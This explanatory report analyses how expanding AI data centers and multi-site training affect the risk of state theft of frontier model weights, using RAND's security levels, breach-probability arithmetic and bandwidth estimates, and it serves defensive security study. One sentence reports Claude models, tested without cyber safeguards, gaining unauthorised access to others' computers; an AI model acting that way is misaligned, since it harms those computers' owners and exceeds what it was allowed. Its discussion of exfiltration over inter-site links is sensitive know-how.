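# How the growth of AI computing sites affects the security of frontier model weights

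## Model weights and what it takes to keep them from a state

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in many layers, and predicts the next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the predictions are good. By the end, most of what the developer spent on data, computing time and know-how has gone into producing the weights.

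A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the most capable, or "frontier", models and keep their weights secret. These companies are quickly adding computing sites, and a site needs a model's weights to run it. They are also spending more on security. Whether security keeps up with the growth in sites depends a good deal on the attacker, and states are the hardest attackers to keep out.

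### What a thief gets

Someone who copies the file does not have to repeat the training. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) listed only two other things the thief would need. The first is computing power for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. RAND estimated that this costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). The second is the architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. Many employees know this small piece of information, and an attacker might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

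Building the same model legitimately costs far more. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At RAND's price for inference, $78 million would buy about 16 trillion tokens of output. Those models are old and prices have changed, but a thief still avoids the entire expense of training.

A stolen copy is also more useful to a wrongdoer than a customer's account. A customer's requests go through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter them, log them or close the account. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without filters or logs and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

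The file is large. Take a model with one trillion weights and store each of them as a 16-bit number, which occupies two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

That is about the right order of magnitude for real systems. RAND estimated that GPT-4 takes up terabytes, and Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". Two terabytes fit on one portable drive, so size alone will not stop someone with physical access to the right machine. But a transfer that large over a network takes time and stands out, which gives the defender a chance to notice it.

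Weights also favour the defender because they are a discrete digital object. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques that make models better. An engineer can give away a technique in a short conversation, whereas a company can, in principle, gather the weights on a few guarded servers. In practice, a frontier model does not stay on a few servers for long.

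### Where the copies are

RAND listed five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal deployment, public serving, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself. A single model can pass through all five.

During training, the weights are split across the memory of thousands of chips, which together always hold a complete copy. The cluster periodically saves this copy to storage, as a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Early checkpoints are poor models, but the last few are nearly as good as the finished model, so the storage can easily contain several checkpoints worth stealing.

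Researchers then load a late checkpoint to test it and train it to follow some instructions and refuse others. They produce variants in the process, and each variant is another full copy unless it consists only of a small add-on to the original.

Employees usually get a new model before customers do. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model in February 2026, internally for coding, data generation and other tasks before releasing it. Some models are never released. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a system that Anthropic's staff use heavily and that the company does not plan to release. A count of released models will therefore miss some of the weights worth protecting, possibly including those of the most capable models.

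Serving a model to the public multiplies the copies of its weights. Machines can only answer a request with the weights loaded, so each group of machines that works as a unit needs a full copy, and the developer adds groups as demand grows. Customers also expect an answer at any hour, so the developer cannot simply cut the machines off from the network. Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 through its own service and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. These are sales channels rather than buildings, and Anthropic's list does not give the number of copies behind each. Where the machines belong to a cloud company, the developer's security can be no better than that company's, as *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues.

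Copies of the weights can also end up on networks that the developer does not closely manage. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and has to work from an accredited network. But Anthropic stated in February that it did not monitor usage there, and it depends on other people's controls.

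Any copy of the weights is equally useful to a thief, who can therefore target the site with the weakest security. "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" is one of the 38 routes of attack in RAND's catalogue, and RAND points out that one such copy can undermine an otherwise comprehensive security system. RAND therefore asks for all copies to be gathered on a limited number of monitored systems, and it places this step quite early in its scale of protection because many other controls depend on it.

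### How strong the attacker is

To build that scale, RAND first sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and then defined five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that each should stop. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew on their estimates, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), of how feasible each of the 38 attack routes would be for each category of attacker. RAND puts a countermeasure in the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the route it blocks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions unchanged in 2026.

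| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Security Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: likely thwarts these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own cyber infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely thwarts most of them |
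| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has far less) | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | SL3: likely thwarts them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4: likely thwarts most of them |
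| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

The figures are rough ceilings. An operation belongs to a category if it is comparable to the one described or weaker.

The SL5 attacker in the last row is a group of about 1,000 specialists who work for years on a single target with up to $1 billion. They include hackers, people who recruit agents, and people who carry out physical operations. Their government can give them legal cover and intercept communications for them. They might bribe an engineer, place a candidate in the company's hiring process, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the data center. RAND judged eight of its 38 routes to be probably out of reach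 for anyone in OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only defended against criminals may never have faced those eight.

SL4 also defends against states, but only against their routine operations. RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. At SL4, the developer isolates the stored weights and protects them with four independent layers of security. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for production use, doubles the layers to eight, and accepts some downtime for the sake of security.

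RAND's assurances also weaken at the higher security levels. SL4 "likely" thwarts "most" standard operations. Suppose a defence stops 95 percent of them and a state launches ten against the same developer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. For SL5, RAND says only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to hold. "State-resistant" in the full sense means SL5 security, and SL4 is a weaker version of it.

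In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and a developer would probably need help from the national security agencies. The experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are therefore best read as an informed consensus on what to build, with much less agreement on how well it would work against a state at full effort.

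### What developers say they can withstand

Anthropic's stronger set of protections, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is meant to protect weights against most attackers. The February Risk Report excludes three groups from that aim: state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, the ten or so non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks of their own, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines the last group as anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

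This makes it hard to place Anthropic on RAND's scale. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which by definition covers insiders. RAND's own example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, who at many companies could presumably request the sort of access described in Anthropic's exclusion. Anthropic's stated aim therefore seems to fall short of SL3 on insiders, even if it meets that level against criminal gangs.

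Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, left the scope unchanged. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by the security blog ai.rud.is, the scope still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with chains of previously unknown exploits. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the section on weights the same way and objects to it. He is worried about Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model that Anthropic has let outsiders use. The objection is fair, because the weights became more valuable between February and August but Anthropic did not change the class of attacker it undertakes to stop.

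In the August report, Anthropic also says it believes no frontier developer, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, currently meets the bar of keeping such attackers out. Anthropic competes with these companies and cannot inspect their systems, though it has little to gain from admitting that it fails the same test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found provisions on weight security in 11 developers' policies, but such provisions describe what a company intends to protect against and cannot show that the protection works. Anthropic's claim is consistent with RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach.

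### Thefts on the public record

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recovery. The press reports it cited concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The two findings can both be true because these were leaks, not break-ins by outside attackers.

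The incidents Anthropic has disclosed in 2026 are of other kinds. In April, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, they could send requests to the models but did not access the weights. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, so nearly all of those two weeks passed before the company knew. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases from later in the year in which Claude models, being tested without their cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to other people's computers.

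No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, but such thefts probably seldom come to light. RAND noted that most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before being discovered. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the high-end state attacks they knew about had never become public. The lack of a confirmed theft is decent evidence that no criminal has stolen frontier weights and put them up for sale, since buyers and victims would tend to notice. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen them, since a state would have good reason to keep its use of a stolen model secret.

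Anthropic also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as developers close off easier ways of copying a model's abilities, such as training a rival model on its answers. Meanwhile, copies of the weights are spreading to more sites and more people. Developers are improving their security, but by Anthropic's account it would not yet stop a determined state.

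## What an attack surface is and how it grows with added sites

An attack surface is all the points and people through which an attacker could reach something valuable, in this case a model's weights. Every data center that holds a copy adds to it. How much each one raises the chance of theft is harder to estimate, because it depends on how thieves would get in. Another site changes little if they would most likely use a login system that all the sites share, but it gives them more technicians to approach if they would use bribery.

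### Measuring the ways in

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposes judging a program's security by counting the opportunities for attack, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts. The usual methods, counting the bugs in a program's code or the public reports of its vulnerabilities, leave out bugs that nobody has found yet, and an attacker may use one of those. The paper sorts the opportunities along three dimensions: the targets an attacker wants to control, together with the "enablers" that help in reaching them; the channels that lead to the targets; and the access rights that limit what anyone can do there. More targets, more channels or more generous rights all make the attack surface larger.

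They tried the idea on several versions of Windows, using 20 kinds of opportunity for attack. A default installation of Windows Server 2003 had a far smaller attack surface than its predecessors. Turning on the built-in web server barely enlarged it, but doing the same on Windows NT 4.0 enlarged the attack surface much more. How much an addition enlarges the attack surface therefore depends on the system that receives it, and this holds for data centers too.

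Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, defined the attack surface more formally, in terms of a program's methods (the functions that exchange data with the outside world), channels (such as network sockets) and data items (such as files). Methods that receive data from outside are entry points, and those that send data out are exit points. The exchange can be indirect, as when an attacker writes to a file that the program reads later. For model weights, exit points matter as much as entry points, because an attacker who gains access still has to transfer terabytes of data out.

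They scored each method, channel and data item by the damage an attacker could do with it relative to the effort of using it. A function that runs with full administrator rights therefore scores higher than one with ordinary rights. A high total means that an attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it with less effort and do more harm, not that the software has many flaws.

This distinction matters less against a state, because a state will probably find a flaw somewhere. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." For example, OpenSSL, which secures a large part of internet traffic, had 21 publicly reported high-severity flaws in nine years. An earlier RAND study found that when someone discovers a flaw and keeps it secret, outsiders take a median of five years to find it too. A capable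 state can therefore expect to know of several unreported flaws at any time.

Neither metric can score a developer's whole fleet of data centers. Both compare similar systems, such as two versions of Windows, and Howard and colleagues deliberately avoided assigning probabilities to attacks. *Attack Surface Definitions*, a systematic literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, reports that security professionals do not agree on what "attack surface" means.

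The broad sense of "attack surface" is the useful one for weights, because thieves can also come through the building or the staff. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing environment of an AI data center into four zones: computing, data storage, access from outside, and management. It adds that comprehensive security must also cover the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the personnel. A developer that opens a new site has to secure much of that list again. Even the cooling can give attackers a way in. In one breach that RAND describes, they reached customer data at the retailer Target by first breaking into the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning.

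### Copies, sites, organisations and people

When a developer expands, it usually adds copies of the weights, sites that hold them, administrative domains, and people with access all together. A site is one physical data center or campus. An administrative domain is all the machines that one organisation's staff and systems control. Any of the four can also increase without the others.

Suppose a developer fills an empty row in an existing hall with servers and loads the model onto them. This adds copies of the model, but the building, operator and staff stay the same. An attacker gains little, because the same guards and login system protect the new servers.

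Suppose the developer moves half of its servers to a second site a few miles away, and the same technicians look after both. The number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access stay the same, but a burglar could try to break into either building, and a spy could try to tap the cable between them.

Next, the developer sells the second site to a cloud company, and the site's technicians move to the new employer. The copies, sites and people stay the same, but there are now two administrative domains instead of one. An attacker who takes over either company's login system can reach a copy, and the developer no longer decides whom the second site hires.

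Finally, the developer lets 50 more researchers open the weight files. The machines stay where they are and no new company is involved, but a state trying to steal the weights now has 50 more people to bribe, threaten or impersonate.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. To ease this conflict, RAND suggests letting most staff use the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult but still lets researchers run experiments. A count of people with access therefore has to distinguish those who can copy the model from those who can only use it, and it has to include people with emergency access. Experts told RAND that even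 in systems with many layers of defence, a few people in operations or legal departments may have "break glass" rights to all the relevant encryption keys.

A new site adds a great deal of risk if it brings a new operator and hundreds of new staff, but much less if the same small team runs it under the same controls. The number of data centers is therefore not enough to judge how much risk expansion has added.

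### The chance of at least one breach

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of what the number of sites can do. Let p be the chance that attackers steal the weights from one particular site within a year. The site then gets through the year safely with chance 1 − p. If there are n sites, all with the same p, and a breach at one makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them get through is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

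chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Take p = 2 percent. This number and the others below are illustrations and not estimates for any real company.

- 3 sites: 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 percent
- 30 sites: 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45.5 percent

Ten times as many sites make a theft almost eight times as likely. The increase is less than tenfold because, with 30 sites, some years would have two or more breaches, and the formula counts each of those years only once.

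To run 30 sites at the old risk of 5.9 percent, the developer would have to make each site about ten times harder to breach, cutting p from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. This follows from (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.98³, which gives p = 1 − 0.98^(1/10). In general, as long as p is small, it has to fall roughly in proportion to the growth in sites, so a developer that doubles its sites has to halve the risk at each one to keep the total risk about the same.

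The formula assumes that every site faces its own attack, which may be too pessimistic. An attacker who can mount only one operation a year has to choose a site. If all 30 are equally strong, the chance of success is 2 percent, the same as with three. Extra sites help such an attacker only if one of them is weaker than the rest. An attacker with a fixed budget could also spread it over many sites, but each attack would be weaker and p would fall.

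A leading state is that short of resources only for its top-priority operations, not its routine ones. The formula that assumes independence therefore fits many moderately strong attempts, while a single all-out effort seems more like choosing the best target.

### Failures that sites share

Real sites often share a login system, firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a machine) and cloud management tools, so their security is not independent. Compromising one of these shared systems can open many sites at once.

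The clearest examples are login systems in which servers admit users who hold a digital credential from a central authority. An attacker who takes over the authority can issue himself credentials that every server trusting it will accept. RAND recounts that in the SolarWinds attack, intruders forged the tokens Microsoft's cloud uses to recognise users, which gave them access to the affected organisations' cloud resources. A flaw in widely used software can have a similar reach. The WannaCry attack, which exploited such a flaw, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

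Shared weaknesses are also a good investment for a state, because finding a flaw in widely used software is expensive but reusing it costs little. RAND judges that an actor who had broken a basic encryption or login scheme could easily use that capability 10,000 times a year, although each use would raise the risk of discovery.

To add this to the formula, let c be the chance that a shared failure exposes the weights within the year. They stay safe only if the shared systems hold, with chance 1 − c, and every site also withstands its own local attacks, with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. If the two kinds of attack are independent of each other, then:

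chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

With c = 20 percent and p still at 2 percent, the risk is 24.7 percent for 3 sites and 56.4 percent for 30. It now grows by a factor of 2.3 instead of nearly eight, mainly because it is already high with three sites. The extra sites still add about 32 percentage points, compared with about 40 before.

What matters most is how the danger divides between shared and local attacks. The last two rows of this table are near the extremes.

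| Illustration | Shared failure (c) | Local breach per site (p) | 3 sites | 30 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sites only | 0% | 2% | 5.9% | 45.5% |
| Shared and local attacks | 20% | 2% | 24.7% | 56.4% |
| Mostly remote attacks on a common login system | 20% | 0.05% | 20.1% | 21.2% |
| Mostly bribery and physical entry | 1% | 2% | 6.8% | 46.0% |

In the third row, going from three sites to 30 raises the risk by about one percentage point. The number of sites makes no difference to a hacker who can forge a login that works at all of them. The developer should spend its money on the login system, because even perfect security at every building would leave the risk at 20 percent.

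In the fourth row, nearly all the risk comes from the number of sites, so a better login system would hardly help. A technician who accepts a bribe in one building usually cannot open a server in another, and a burglar has to enter each building separately. Thirty sites also employ more technicians than three sites do, so an attacker trying to recruit one has a better chance of finding someone with debts or a grudge.

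Shared and local attacks sometimes overlap, because attackers can use a local breach to reach a shared system. According to RAND, the intruders who attacked the Sands hotel company broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior systems engineer's credentials on it, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. If attackers can move between a developer's sites in the same way, c also rises with n, and even a site that holds no weights can add to the risk.

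### The weakest copy

So far every site has had the same p. If the sites differ, the weakest one matters most. Suppose 29 sites each have a 0.2 percent chance of a breach and the thirtieth has a 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one site is breached is then 10.4 percent, nearly double the 5.8 percent it would be if the thirtieth matched the others. An attacker who can make only one attempt and knows which site is weakest will choose that site, so the overall chance of a breach is 5 percent.

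Economists call this pattern "weakest link." Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied goods that a community's members provide through separate contributions. Under his weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, and under his best-shot rule, only the largest. Economists had usually assumed that it gets the sum. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same distinction to computer security, using a city wall as an example. If the city's safety depends on the lowest point of its wall, building the wall higher elsewhere doesn't make the city safer.

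Model weights follow the weakest-link rule because a thief needs only one copy. If a thief steals one of 30 copies, keeping the other 29 safe does not reduce the loss.

Varian also worked out how much effort people will make under this rule. Say a developer and a cloud company each hold a copy. Each chooses a level of effort, x₁ or x₂, and the chance P that the weights stay safe depends on the lower of the two. If safety is worth v₁ to the developer and each unit of effort costs it c₁ (a price here, not the chance of a shared failure), the developer's expected payoff is:

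P(min(x₁, x₂)) × v₁ − c₁x₁

Once the developer's effort (x₁) exceeds the cloud company's (x₂), further effort costs the developer money without raising the minimum, so the developer stops. The cloud company reasons in the same way. If each acts only in its own interest, the best level they can reach is the one preferred by the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost. A cloud company presumably loses less than the developer when someone steals the developer's weights. If so, the cloud company's preference determines the level for both. Varian's remedy is a required standard of care, under which a party that falls short pays for the other's loss. A developer could write such a standard into its contracts.

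In Varian's model, adding participants makes the system less reliable if their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is expensive. Adding identical participants does not affect reliability. In the breach formula, however, 30 identical sites are much riskier than three, because each site has its own chance to fail, whereas Varian's system succeeds or fails once, according to its lowest level of effort. His result therefore fits an attacker with a single attempt, while the formula fits an attacker with many. In both cases, adding a site with weaker security increases the risk.

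*The Weakest Link Fallacy* disputes the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, on the ground that competent engineers never build a secure system as a chain. They build in spare strength, as they do with planes and bridges. This is a good point about the defences within one site, where a thief must get past the guards, then into the server, then through the encryption, and a strong layer can make up for a weak one. If the layers fail independently, the thief's chance of success is the product of the chances of getting past each layer. Adding a layer that stops nine out of ten of the attackers who reach it would cut p from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, which is the improvement that 30 sites required.

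The tenfold improvement is harder than that suggests, because the developer needs the extra layer at all 30 sites, including those that other companies run, and the layer has to fail independently of the existing ones. RAND warns that modest layering may not stop an attacker who holds 50 unknown flaws instead of two. The essay's point also does not apply to copies of the weights at separate sites, because an attacker can steal one copy without first breaching the site that holds another.

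### Two hard cases

If one building holds a thousand identical servers, each with a full copy of the weights and a 0.1 percent chance of a breach per year, the formula for independent sites gives a 63 percent annual chance of at least one breach. That is almost certainly far too high. In terms of risk, the building is much closer to one site than to a thousand, because the servers run the same software behind the same doors, so an attack will generally work on all of them or none.

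Simply counting attack opportunities would overstate the risk of adding identical servers. An early method for measuring Windows' attack surface added a feature's score again for each instance, so a thousand servers with the same open connection would score a thousand times as much as one. The extra servers do add a little risk, because technicians replace more failed parts, more old drives leave the building, and administrators have more chances to misconfigure a machine. Careful procedures can keep each of these risks small.

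When two sites belong to different companies, there may be only two copies of the weights, but an attacker can choose between two login systems, two workforces and two sets of suppliers, and can also attack the connection over which the weights travel. If one company has a 1 percent chance of a breach and the other has a 4 percent chance, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99 × 0.96, or about 5 percent. This combined risk also applies to the safer company's customers, because a breach at either company could expose the same weights.

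Using two companies makes it less likely that one compromise gives an attacker access to both sites. This helps keep a service running but does almost nothing to prevent theft, because a thief needs access to only one site. The two companies are also not completely separate. They may use the same chips and firmware, and if the developer's engineers log in to both from the same laptops, a hacker who controls one of those laptops may be able to reach both.

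### When copies are concentrated

If more sites mean more risk of theft, a developer might want to keep everything in one building, where it could spend its whole security budget. For a single model, a successful breach there would be no worse than at one of many sites, since a thief needs only one copy. But the developer would probably keep all its models in that building, along with late checkpoints of the next one, so a single breach could expose them all. A state would also know where to send its people, and could spend years targeting one building's staff and equipment.

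Outages are the stronger argument against a single site. The best-shot rule roughly applies here, because if any site can take over for the others, the service goes down only when all of them fail. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance of a major failure in a given year and, in the worst case, all the failures happen at the same time. With one site, the chance of a total outage is 2 percent. With three independent sites, it is 0.02³, or 0.0008 percent. The two added sites that raised the risk of theft from 2 percent to 5.9 percent therefore almost eliminate the risk of a total outage. In practice, one surviving site could not carry all the traffic, and a shared failure could still bring down all three.

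A developer can protect the weights from destruction without adding as much risk of theft by storing an encrypted backup in another building and keeping the key elsewhere. Someone who steals only the backup can't run the model. However, the developer can't use the backup to serve customers unless the second site also has the key.

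## Training one model across several data centers

A developer that wanted to train its next model in a single building for security reasons might have trouble finding enough electricity, because the largest training runs need more power every year and each location's supply is limited. Developers have therefore begun to link distant data centers and train one model across them. Each linked site usually holds a full copy of the weights, and the sites exchange so much data that a stolen copy could be hard to notice in the traffic.

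### Power at a single site

In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI ranked the New Carlisle campus first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware as of November. Amazon owns the campus and Anthropic uses it. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was second with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene was third with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. About four in five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

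The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest campus now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

Training may need more than that. Epoch AI expects the power demand of the largest training runs to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 per year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW), or 4,000 to 16,000 megawatts, by 2030. Another Epoch paper, covered by the news site PYMNTS in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in June 2030 if past trends continue. Reaching 9 GW from New Carlisle's present size would take about three doublings in three and a half years.

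A single campus might supply the low end of Epoch's range, which is consistent with plans companies have already announced. The high end would require as much power as about seven campuses of the size planned for Wisconsin, but a developer could divide the run among several sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes splitting a 10 GW run into ten blocks of about 1 GW, because it is easier to secure the power in ten places than in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates such a run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt campuses first. A developer that cared enough about security could therefore probably put off training across sites for a while by accepting somewhat smaller models.

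### Who trains across sites

Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the availability of land and power now makes it necessary to spread training over several locations. A dedicated fibre network connects its Wisconsin campus to one in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire, so that both can work on the same training job. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of new and repurposed fibre for this network. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the Atlanta campus also connects to older AI supercomputers and the rest of the company's Azure cloud.

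Neither announcement names a model that trained on both campuses. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions yet, because nobody had reached Microsoft's scale. The announcements are therefore better evidence of what Microsoft is preparing for than of what it had done by late 2025.

Google has been doing this for longer, having trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. Kryś, Sharma and Egan, who study the governance of such training, list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as further examples. These examples are consistent with Russinovich's remark only if the runs were much smaller than the ones he had in mind, or their sites were closer together.

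OpenAI uses both Fairwater campuses. It also uses Stargate campuses, for which Quartz (2026) reported about seven gigawatts of planned capacity. Epoch AI's data shows who uses each campus, but not whether one training run spans several of them. Google has almost certainly trained frontier models across sites, and OpenAI has probably done so at least once, but it is unclear how often either does so.

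### What crosses the link

The simplest way to use two sites is data-parallel training, in which both train the same model on different data. Each step works like this:

1. Both sites start with identical weights, and each takes its own batch of training text.
2. Each site runs its batch through the model and computes a gradient. This is a list with one number per weight, giving the direction and amount by which a change in that weight would affect the model's error.
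3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each site uses the average to adjust its own copy of the weights. The two copies are identical again, and the next step begins.

Each site contains thousands of chips that all compute gradients. The chip maker NVIDIA arranges the exchange of gradients in three stages to keep most of the traffic off the long link between sites. First, the chips within each site add up their gradients, and each chip keeps one part of the sum. The two sites then exchange and combine these parts. Finally, the chips within each site share the combined result.

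In a test, NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips split between Oracle data centers near Chicago and in Ashburn, Virginia. The sites are about 1,000 kilometres apart, and a signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds. Training ran at over 96 percent of the speed that the same number of chips reached in one data center. Distance is therefore not much of an obstacle if the link has enough capacity.

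The capacity required is large. For the earlier example of a 2 TB model with one trillion weights, the gradient also takes up 2 TB at the same 16-bit precision, and each site has to send about that much at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, which is only an illustration, the link needs this capacity in each direction:

2 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second, or 1,600 gigabits per second (Gbps)

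The same link could carry a complete copy of the weights in 10 seconds. Whatever the step length, a link can send the weights as fast as it can send a full gradient.

A fast link between data centers lets an intruder at a well-guarded site send the weights out through a site with weaker controls on outgoing data. The second site already has the weights, so moving them there helps a thief only if they can then get them out. The link also makes theft harder to notice, because training routinely involves transfers of several terabytes between sites.

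Someone who tapped the link and could read the traffic would not necessarily obtain a working model. One step's gradient is a list of adjustments, which is useless without the weights it applies to. An eavesdropper could in principle update an old copy of the weights if they also had every later gradient and the details of the training method. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which machines send their gradients to a central server and fetch the updated weights from it. This exposes more if the server is at another site, because the weights themselves then cross the link.

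### Sending less

A link of 1,600 Gbps is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to train with less traffic. In DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, each site trains alone for a number of steps, H, before it exchanges anything. It then subtracts its new weights from those it started with. With M sites, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₘ)]

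Here θ stands for the weights that all sites started from, and θ₁ to θₘ for the weights that each site reached. The system uses Δ to update θ, and every site starts the next round from the updated weights. Δ has as many numbers as the gradient, so each exchange is as large as before, but it happens only once every H steps, which reduces total traffic by a factor of H.

Later versions avoid sending everything at once. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at every step, so each fragment was exchanged every 24 steps. A central synchroniser merges the fragments from whichever groups of machines are ready, while the others keep training.

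*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a simulation in which training across eight data centers required 198 Gbps of bandwidth with data-parallel training and 0.84 Gbps with the new method, about 236 times less. Google also trained a real model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing links between data centers can generally provide.

Developers can also compress what they send. When Douillard and colleagues rounded the differences from 16 bits to 4, the model's error rose by 0.09 percent, but at 2 bits it rose by 32 percent. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a further reduction for a small language model trained on two machines. DiLoCo moved 94 gigabytes during the run when the machines synchronized every 128 steps, while the paper's variant moved 6.7 gigabytes with nearly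 the same accuracy.

All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. Douillard and colleagues found that their method kept pace with ordinary training as models grew from 2 to 9 billion weights, which is encouraging, but a model with a trillion weights is more than 100 times larger. If the methods do carry over, the 2 TB model with 10-second steps would need roughly the following:

| Exchange | Data sent by each site | Average rate | Time to send all 2 TB at that rate |
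|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 2 TB every 10 seconds | 1,600 Gbps | 10 seconds |
| Every 24 steps, 16 bits | 2 TB every 4 minutes | 67 Gbps | 4 minutes |
| Every 24 steps, 4 bits | 0.5 TB every 4 minutes | 17 Gbps | 16 minutes |
| Every 512 steps, 4 bits | 0.5 TB every 85 minutes | 0.8 Gbps | 5.7 hours |

The last row is the most speculative, because the momentum paper tried H = 512 on small models, with some loss of accuracy, and without 4-bit rounding. Even in that row, a thief with sole use of the link could send the full weights in several hours. That gives a defender time to react if somebody notices, but it is a minor inconvenience to a state whose hackers may already have spent months inside the network.

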